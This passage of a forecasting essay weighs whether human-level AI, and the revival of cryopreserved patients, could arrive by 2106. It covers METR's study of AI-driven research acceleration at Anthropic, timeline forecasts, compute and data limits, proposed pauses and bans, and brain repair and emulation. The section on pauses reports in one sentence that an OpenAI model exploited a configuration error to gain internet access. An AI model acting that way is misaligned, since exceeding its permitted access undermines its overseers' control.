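The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They were confident that faster growth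 in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their explanation doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company can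 spend more on staff and experiments without training larger models.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it's hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

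Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and writing code 12 times as fast doesn't make a company progress 12 times as fast, because its programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next.

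For now, people remain essential to AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that it will soon do more by itself. OpenAI also describes human researchers as central. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold calls for caution but doesn't mean that AI can do the research alone.

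METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in this finding. So the evidence makes a self-sustaining loop more plausible without showing that one has begun.

### What the AI Futures Project concluded

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. By early 2026, actual progress had fallen behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, later raising this to about 75%.

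The group also maintains a mathematical model of how automation changes the speed of research. METR's report on Anthropic surprised the group, which calculates that the findings imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large or larger in November 2026 was less than 4%.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They estimated its arrival date in several ways.

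| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | median of February 2027 |

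The last date moves later when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The methods agree fairly well, but they draw on much of the same information about Anthropic. If those data exaggerate progress, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, admit that their modelling may contain errors, and could not establish why their earlier model was wrong.

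The authors revised their forecasts quickly, which is a reason for caution. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They may have been right to respond to new evidence, but a forecast that changed this much in three months could change again.

### Early dates and what they refer to

The forecasts below concern different milestones, and several of them assume that nobody slows the work down.

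| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | company target of March 2028 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

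The first milestone is harder to reach than human-level AI, so that forecast implies human-level AI by the same date. A forecast of an AI that can do AI research doesn't, because such a system might run experiments very well and still be unable to teach a class or negotiate a contract. Most forecasters who expect such a system make the separate prediction that it would soon produce human-level AI.

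Even people who agree that progress has accelerated disagree about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody tried to slow the work and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are a few years away. It quotes Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

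Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years of early 2026. Definitions of AGI vary, and OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal for one kind of system. A company may set such a goal partly to motivate its staff. These companies also have a commercial interest in early dates. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to study its data. METR doesn't sell AI, but it depends on the companies for access, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

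Alexander, a blogger, has no such product to sell. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, and that its remaining faults are confusion, lack of initiative and making things up. He relies on METR's time horizons and thinks the abilities that are harder to measure are improving about as fast. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, so his forecast isn't independent of the others.

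His reasons for later dates include a shortage of computing power from about 2028 and the possibility that AI can't learn continuously as an employee does. He also suggests that improvement may be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less material to train on. He gives a 25% probability to dates after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". His probability of arrival by 2106 is therefore between 75% and 100%, depending on how much of that 25% he would assign to the years before then.

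## Reasons to expect a late arrival or none

People give several separate reasons for expecting human-level AI to come late, but most support a delay of years or decades, which usually leaves the date within the eighty-year window. For it to arrive after 2106, something would have to hold back progress for most of the century, or human-level AI would have to be far harder to build than most researchers believe.

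### Limits on computing power and data

AI developers have improved their systems largely by using more computing power each year, and they can't keep increasing it at the present rate. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, partly because the company has taken a larger share of the world's AI chips. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and the amount they use quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total, and they could keep quadrupling only if world spending more than doubled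 every year. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new data center takes one to two years and a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Companies can sometimes build faster, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data center in 122 days. Supply was still growing fast in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

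The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow because each gain in ability now costs more. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra computing power. Most of its benefit comes from letting a model think for longer before it answers, which makes every answer more expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion from February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a slight slowdown in 2026. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress sped up. That counts against a slowdown in 2026, but Ord's main prediction, for 2027 onward, can't be checked yet. He had also warned that scores might keep rising on tests that ignore cost, because companies could spend more on each attempt.

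Training text is running short too. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will run out of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculates that the largest model of 2028 could make good use of 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, an unfiltered copy of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can reuse a text about five times with little loss, but the benefit fades after that. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects AI-written text, images, sound and video to fill the gap. People also learn from far less text than language models do, so more efficient methods must be possible, but nobody knows when researchers will find them.

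Nesov also estimates how long a slowdown could last. The largest training systems have become about 3.55 times as powerful each year, a pace that would make them about 2,000 times as powerful in 2028 as in 2022. Keeping that pace would require a $770 billion system by 2030, and Nesov doubts that anyone will pay for one unless AI has become far more useful by then. If spending stops growing in 2028, computing power will increase only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050. After a discussion with readers, Nesov moved the date to 2045 and said he doesn't particularly expect this scenario but can't rule it out.

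Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn slower growth in computing power into a delay in ability. In their model, AI improves when developers train it with more computing power or find better algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

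If computing power doubles half as often, the horizon does too. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed the same. The relationship was roughly as predicted, with some flattening for the largest models.

| Source | Cause of the slowdown | Milestone | Date without it | Date with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
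| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's computing power grows more slowly from about 2028 | 50% time horizon of one month | 2029 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI | Construction takes longer | One company has $1 trillion worth of computing power | about 2030 | about 2035 |
| Nesov | Spending stops growing in 2028 | Second 2,000-fold increase in training power | 2034 | 2045 to 2050 |

The model of Whitfill and colleagues projects that the 80% horizon will reach the one-month mark seven years later than it would if growth did not slow. Delays are longer for higher standards because AI has to make more of the progress toward them after growth has slowed.

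Nesov's scenario can be tested against the eighty-year claim with the same model. OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. If computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year from now on, the horizon would too, doubling about every two years. METR's 80% horizon in May would need 9.3 doublings to reach a full working year, which would take about 19 years, until 2045. For that to take eighty years, computing power would have to grow by only about 8% a year.

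*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on LessWrong, predicts fast progress even if spending levels off. It estimates that better algorithms triple the effect of the same computing power each year and that cheaper hardware adds a factor of 1.4, for a combined tenfold gain every 1.6 years. The disagreement is over whether algorithms would keep improving that fast without ever larger experiments. Limits on computing power might cause a delay of only a few years if they would, but around two decades if they wouldn't. The delay could be even longer if chips also stopped getting cheaper, which one of Nesov's readers suggested could happen because chip research depends on growing sales.

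### Abilities that language models may lack

Other critics think language models lack something that no amount of computing power will supply. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that a system built to predict the next word can't reach human-level intelligence. As Sarma and colleagues summarize his case, such systems have no model of how the world works, don't learn through senses and can't plan. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only tens of thousands, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, so this method works badly for learning about the physical world. LeCun proposes systems that watch the world and predict an abstract description of what happens next.

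The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all recent AI, can produce human-level AI. Another suspected obstacle is the lack of continual learning. Language models keep little from one task to the next except notes, whereas a new employee improves over months on the job.

These critics mostly disagree with the heads of AI companies about methods and the next few years. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with some chance of a much longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. For people who think deep learning has fundamental limits, Sarma and colleagues give an implied date of the 2050s or later, and arrival in the 2050s would still leave about half of the eighty years.

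A stronger version of the argument adds that present systems can't invent their own replacements. In that case, AI that speeds up routine research would not help much, and progress would depend on people having the right ideas. Suppose that breakthroughs of the necessary size come at random, once every 30 years on average. The chance of at least one in eighty years is

1 − e^(−80/30) ≈ 93%

If human-level AI needs three such breakthroughs, the chance of getting them all by 2106 falls to 50%, and if it needs five, to 13%. Nobody knows how many are needed or how often they occur. But anyone who rejects the eighty-year claim on these grounds has to believe that several large discoveries are missing, or that such discoveries are very rare.

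Later results have weakened some past doubts about deep learning. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-3 had scored about 43% on MMLU, a broad exam, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to human experts. In 2019 François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that a system should not be able to solve from memory. By February 2026, a Google model had scored about 85% on a harder version. In 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning kept producing gains with more training, or that the gains spread far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Since then, METR's time horizons have grown several times longer, and OpenAI's agents have begun to complete real research tasks.

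A high benchmark score doesn't show that a system has the general understanding that Marcus and LeCun ask for, and developers may have tuned their models to such tests. METR's latest results still show AI doing poorly on tasks that need judgement. The evidence has overturned claims that progress was about to stop, but it hasn't settled whether present methods are enough for human-level AI.

### Physical work and the last few tasks

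AI's abilities are very uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited the system, but substantially worse work on other tasks. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

One reason to expect the unevenness to last, according to Ord, is that companies use reinforcement learning mainly on work that a computer can check and that they are willing to pay for. Rare jobs, and jobs where success is hard to define, may therefore get little attention. Physical work has a further obstacle, since someone has to manufacture and maintain the robots.

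This matters most for definitions that require AI to do every task, as HLMI does. Suppose that human work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and that each has a 99.9% chance of being one AI can do by 2106. If the tasks were independent, the chance that AI could do all of them would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If they all depended on the same advance, it would be 99.9%. The true chance is somewhere between, because an advance that solves one task usually helps with others. But a single hard task could still delay HLMI for decades after AI had mastered everything else.

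Some researchers conclude from this unevenness that AGI isn't a meaningful threshold and that nobody can forecast its arrival. Sarma and colleagues reply that defining AGI as AI that can perform every task remains clear even when progress is uneven. Judging how much work remains is harder than defining the threshold.

A definition that allows a few exceptions largely avoids the delay. Alexander's definition of AGI, for example, requires it to do only 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Most of the tasks AI still couldn't do would not matter to a person in storage, unless they included something revival research needs, such as delicate laboratory work.

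### Slow adoption after a fast invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. Companies must reorganize their work, regulators must approve new uses, and courts must decide who pays when something goes wrong. Workers and voters may also resist. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who hold this kind of view expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, but disagree about when AGI will be invented. For example, a person can consistently expect AGI in 2032 and an economy that still looks familiar in 2045.

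The early evidence is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labor market as a whole through early 2024. A randomized trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers thought they had worked 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since that trial, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

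In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the lag between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the lag is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He says that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were invaluable. AI might spread faster because it could do much of the installation and training itself. He considers regulation the best reason to expect a longer lag, but notes that it has delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

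Slow adoption could also slow AI development. Developers need revenue to buy more chips, and Nesov's scenario begins with AI earning too little. If businesses take twenty years to find uses for AI, investors may stop paying for larger systems long before anyone builds human-level AI.

If adoption follows invention, the time it takes adds to the wait for the technology's effects. If researchers invent human-level AI in 2050 and adoption takes forty years, as it did for electricity in the slowest cases, the effects still arrive by 2090. With the same lag, if they invent it in 2075, the effects don't arrive until 2115. But research may not have to wait for the rest of the economy, because one well-funded laboratory could start using the technology at once.

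### Economic collapse and war

Investors could lose confidence in AI and stop paying for new data centers. Nesov compares this to the collapse of internet companies around 2000. The largest projects of that boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and many of the companies behind them failed. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies were each spending about $80 billion a year. An AI crash could ruin today's leading AI companies and delay the next round of growth by a decade or two, but it wouldn't erase what researchers had learned.

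A war that destroyed the leading chip factories would also delay AI. According to Epoch, replacing a factory takes four to five years, and replacing the equipment makers and skilled staff could take longer. Only a disaster that ended advanced industry for generations would be likely to delay human-level AI past 2106, and few cryonics storage facilities would survive it.

### Pauses and bans

At least one AI company has already slowed down on purpose, though only briefly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Training resumed on 1 October.

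In mid-September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and other companies responded with their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Many researchers would support a slowdown. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 39.2% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

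A slowdown of a year or two would hardly change an eighty-year forecast, though it could matter greatly for safety. The median LEAP expert's probability of AGI rises by 20 percentage points between 2065 and 2100, or about 0.6 points a year. At that rate, a two-year delay would lower the probability for 2106 by about one point, and a twenty-year halt would lower it by about 11 points.

A US bill would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a review process, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Nesov estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations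 to train GPT-4 in 2022, so the pause would apply to new systems trained with just over half as much computation. The bill was still in committee after the November elections. Its permanent ban covers superintelligence, so it would still allow human-level AI if lawmakers and courts can tell the two apart.

A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker over time. If algorithms improved by only 10% a year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve in eighty years what takes about 2,000 times as many operations today. The cost of computation has also been falling tenfold about every seven years, and if that continued, more and more people could afford to break the limit in secret. For a ban to last until 2106, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and perhaps also restrict research into algorithms or the sale of ordinary chips.

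A ban would also have to cover every country able to build advanced AI. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report on a protest in San Francisco in November, quotes a demonstrator who says that if only the United States slows down, China will take the lead. The protesters want the two countries to sign a treaty. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an agreement modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty has lasted almost sixty years and probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since it was signed. A ban on AI that failed as often would not prevent human-level AI, because only one developer would have to succeed in building it.

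Governments are a long way from such an agreement. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that in November the UN Secretary-General was still asking countries to start discussing a common framework for AI risks. The same month, countries negotiating over autonomous weapons agreed only to work towards rules by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. A serious AI disaster could change governments' minds quickly. Without one, a ban lasting most of the century looks unlikely. Such a ban is, however, one of the few events that could delay human-level AI past 2106 while leaving patients safely in storage.

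### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that no computer program can match the human mind. He starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose says that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician must be doing something that no set of rules, and therefore no program, can do. He suspects that the brain relies on physical processes that a computer can't simulate.

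If Penrose's argument is right, ordinary computers will never be able to do some kinds of human thinking. But Gödel's statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent, and a program can prove this too. To do better than the program, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody can check this for a system as complicated as a human brain. This is why few logicians accept the argument. Even if Penrose is right, AI might still do nearly every intellectual task, since very few jobs depend on recognizing Gödel's statements. Engineers might also learn to build machines that use the same physics as the brain.

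The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a locked room and receiving questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. By following a detailed rulebook, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He compared this to a computer, which also only follows rules.

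A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Philosophers still disagree, but their dispute doesn't affect when human-level AI will arrive. Searle accepts for the sake of argument that the room answers perfectly, and a machine that designed good medical treatments would be just as useful if it understood nothing. His argument matters more for revival by whole brain emulation, because anyone who accepts it has reason to doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind.

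## From human-level AI to reviving a preserved person

Even after human-level AI arrives, people or machines would still have to invent a way to repair or reconstruct a preserved brain, test it, and get permission to use it on patients. Supporters of cryonics hope AI will do most of this work because the job looks too big for human doctors. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. A surgeon who repaired one synapse every second would need about three million years to repair them all.

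### From surgeon-machines to superintelligence

Cryonics supporters have expected machines to repair preserved people since the movement began. Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched it in the 1960s, imagined "surgeon-machines" restoring frozen brains cell by cell (quoted in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*). He also described a second industrial revolution, "now barely beginning", in which machines would replace human brains and computers would eventually "really think" (quoted in Vice).

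Ettinger did not explain how a surgeon-machine would work, but Eric Drexler, who studied engineering at MIT, tried to. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985) presented cell repair machines as a way to keep people healthy indefinitely and linked them to cryonics. Living cells already use molecular machines to copy and mend their DNA, and Drexler thought engineers could build artificial ones controlled by tiny computers. *Engines of Creation*, published a year later, described devices small enough to travel along capillaries and repair cells from inside. Drexler expected AI to speed up the design work.

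The book also makes an argument that supporters still rely on, and the blog page *a door to future* (2018) reproduces the passage. Drexler divides the procedure into two parts, stopping the patient's decay and later reversing the process, and points out that people today need to master only the first.

Ralph Merkle then applied these ideas to the brain. He argues in *Will Cryonics Work?* that reviving a well-preserved patient would break no law of physics, so the technology is mainly a matter of time, and he puts the chance of success at 85% or more. Because that figure assumes good preservation, no collapse of civilization, and molecular nanotechnology that develops more or less as expected, it leaves out most of what critics doubt.

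In 2018 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought cryonics should probably work, but that reviving people might take machine superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because the process damages so many cells, according to extracts in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why things aren’t looking good for cryogenically frozen people*. On this view, human-level AI might not be enough. Cathal O'Connell, a biofabrication researcher who answered the same question, said that everyone frozen so far had turned to "mush" and would never be revived. His objection is about the state of the tissue, so forecasts about AI can't resolve it.

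### Repairing the brain molecule by molecule

One route to revival would restore the patient's own brain. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas has worked out in detail, machines would clear the patient's blood vessels and install a transport system inside them. From there, sensors would scan the surrounding tissue for features as small as 100 nanometres, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A computer would then plan the repair, and tiny robots would replace the damaged molecules.

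In Merkle's version, machines take the brain apart layer by layer, record where the molecules were, and rebuild it from new material or from the original atoms. The scans would be about a thousand times as detailed as those in Freitas's version, but the machinery is much further from anything that exists.

AI could help with both. It could design the robots, test the designs in simulation and plan trillions of repairs. It could also work out what some of the damaged tissue used to look like. If ice has torn a nerve fibre, an AI might match the two ends by their width, direction and chemistry.

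But suppose a synapse was equally likely to have been strong or weak before the patient died, and the damage has left both kinds looking exactly alike. Even a superintelligent AI could only guess, and across a million such synapses it would get about half wrong. It might build a healthy brain without the patient's memories. If enough of the brain were damaged in this way, the patient would have suffered information-theoretic death.

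Nobody has built a molecular repair robot. If the designs depend on chemistry that fails in practice, a better designer will find this out sooner but can't make them work either.

McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in biostasis, a broader name for cryonics and related methods, how likely it was that each approach would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Respondents were told to assume that storage had not failed and that technology had advanced as far as the methods might require. The average answer was 53% for molecular reconstruction like Merkle's and 23% for Freitas's repair from inside the blood vessels. The respondents were mostly researchers, whom the team found through a biostasis conference and professional networks. Many have careers that depend on the field, so their estimates are probably optimistic.

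### Emulating the brain

Whole brain emulation avoids the need for repair. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth proposes embedding a chemically fixed brain in a solid material, cutting it into thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons and synapses through the images, and researchers would turn the result into a working computer model. The model could then operate in a virtual world or control a robot body.

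AI is already useful for tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes. Andrew McKenzie, who led the survey of specialists, expects computing advances to make this correction much faster within five to ten years. In *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, he argues that the main obstacle will then be understanding how the brain works. A wiring map doesn't directly show how each cell responds to the signals it receives. AI might learn to predict a cell's electrical behavior from its shape and molecules, but researchers would first have to measure all three in a great many living cells. If the problem requires a lot of this laboratory work, AI's faster thinking will speed up progress less.

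In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists whether a well-preserved animal brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40% if researchers had only general data on how the species' brain cells behave, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain while it was alive. Cryonics patients don't leave such recordings, and a later AI couldn't make them once brain activity has stopped, so the lower figure is the relevant one for these patients.

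Researchers have built a model of a fruit fly's whole brain from electron microscope images, and it partly reproduced the fly's feeding behavior. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, and an emulation of a patient would also need the memories that distinguish one person from another.

The biostasis specialists were more hopeful about emulation than about repair. On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically possible for people preserved by 2025, and about two thirds expected it to be the first method available. Of the 22 respondents, 16 at least leaned towards thinking that the person would survive as an emulation, and five leaned the other way. In another survey, only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

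Experiments may never settle whether a person survives emulation, because a faithful emulation of someone who expected to survive would report that it had survived either way. McKenzie and colleagues note in their research roadmap that some critics think an emulation needs hardware whose parts interact physically as the brain's do, so an ordinary computer might not be enough. A patient who rejects emulation has to wait for repair technology, which most of the specialists expect to take longer.

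### How long the gap might last

In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the worldwide rate of technological improvement was to increase dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of this happening within two years and an 80% chance within thirty years.

The question covers technology in general, and revival might lag behind it. The table shows when specialists expect some of the necessary steps. The neuroscientists gave the dates for emulation, and the biostasis specialists gave those for cryopreservation.

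| Milestone | When respondents saw an even chance of it |
|---|---|
| Emulation of a roundworm | median answer 2045 |
| Emulation of a mouse | median answer 2065 |
| Emulation of a human | median answer 2125 |
| Reversible cryopreservation of a whole laboratory animal | by 2050, according to 55% |
| Reversible cryopreservation of a human patient | by 2100, according to 79% |

The last two milestones require the animal or patient to recover to a long-lived, healthy state. Seventy percent of the specialists said they could not be 90% sure of reaching the human milestone before 2100, if ever. McKenzie expects both milestones to take longer than his respondents do. A single mixture of cryoprotectants would have to suit every organ in the body, and researchers can't yet preserve many of those organs even individually.

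Reversible cryopreservation would also come too late for people already in storage. It would be a new procedure that avoids most of the damage, so doctors could use it on future patients and rewarm them later. Someone preserved in 2026 with an older method would still need repair or emulation.

The neuroscientists' date of 2125 for a human emulation is about twenty years too late for the eighty-year timetable. The date is rough because the list of years they had to choose from jumped from 2095 to 2125. They gave a 10% chance of success by 2075 and 90% by 2200. The published results don't show how much help from AI they assumed. McKenzie finds 2125 reasonable, but says his own forecasts leave out truly transformative AI.

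A simple calculation shows how much AI might shorten the wait. Suppose that W years of ordinary research remain when human-level AI arrives, that AI does most of this work k times as fast, and that a fraction f can't go any faster because it consists of slow experiments, trials and approvals. The remaining time is

T = W × [f + (1 − f)/k]

If human-level AI arrives in 2047 and a human emulation would otherwise have come in 2125, W is 78 years. If k is 10 and all the work can be accelerated, it takes about 8 years and finishes in 2055. If 30% of the work can't be accelerated, it takes about 29 years and finishes in 2076. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 then saves only about five years, because the slow 30% still takes about 23 years.

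If human-level AI arrives late, less time remains to develop emulation. With the same 30% and a tenfold speed-up, human-level AI in 2090 would lead to an emulation in about 2103, and AI in 2098 to one in about 2108. These dates depend on an invented value for f and on the assumption that emulation is possible. They are also dates for the first human emulation, which researchers would presumably make from an unusually well-preserved brain. A patient with heavy damage might wait much longer.

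Showing that a revived mouse lives a normal life takes two or three years, however quickly an AI can analyze the results, and following human patients takes longer. Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients* predicts that researchers will have to test any revival procedure on human subjects before using it on people in storage. Because ethics limit such tests, it also predicts heavy use of computer simulations, emulations and devices that monitor nerve impulses. The problem is especially serious for methods that take the brain apart, since a failed attempt could destroy the only copy of the patient's memories. AI could reduce the number of trials, but people would still have to decide what risk is acceptable and who may consent for a patient in storage.

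Some writers expect revival technology to need more than human-level AI. *Artificial intelligence in life extension* divides the medical uses of AI into three stages. It places implants and AI systems that diagnose and treat illness in the stage when AI approaches human level, and mind uploading and nanotechnological bodies only in the last stage, superintelligence. If that is right, the wait for revival includes the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

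Forecasters on Metaculus also seem to expect a long gap between human-level AI and revival. In May 2025, Metaculus' *Before 1 January 2050, will any human cryonically preserved for at least* (2018) showed a 2% chance of a revival by 2050. On related questions, forecasters gave a 7% chance of resuscitating a cryonically frozen person before 2100 and a 50% chance of resuscitation or emulation before 2200. In February 2025, the platform's median date for the first general AI system was 2030, seventy years before 2100. Different people may have answered the AI and cryonics questions, and the 7% also allows for patients who are too damaged to revive or who thaw before then.

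### How well present methods preserve the brain

AI that arrives in 2050 can't improve a preservation done in 2026. Conventional cryopreservation, which uses cryoprotectants without a fixative, draws water out of the brain and can shrink it considerably. The shrinkage makes synapses hard to identify under a microscope, so the connections may still be there but are difficult to check. It may also hide other damage.

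There is better evidence for aldehyde-based methods. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians treat the brain with a fixative before they add cryoprotectants and cool it. The company 21st Century Medicine used this method to win two Brain Preservation Foundation prizes, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. To win, it had to show that researchers could follow the connections between neurons in samples from throughout the brain. Nobody has published equally good results for a whole brain with any other method, or for a whole human brain with any method.

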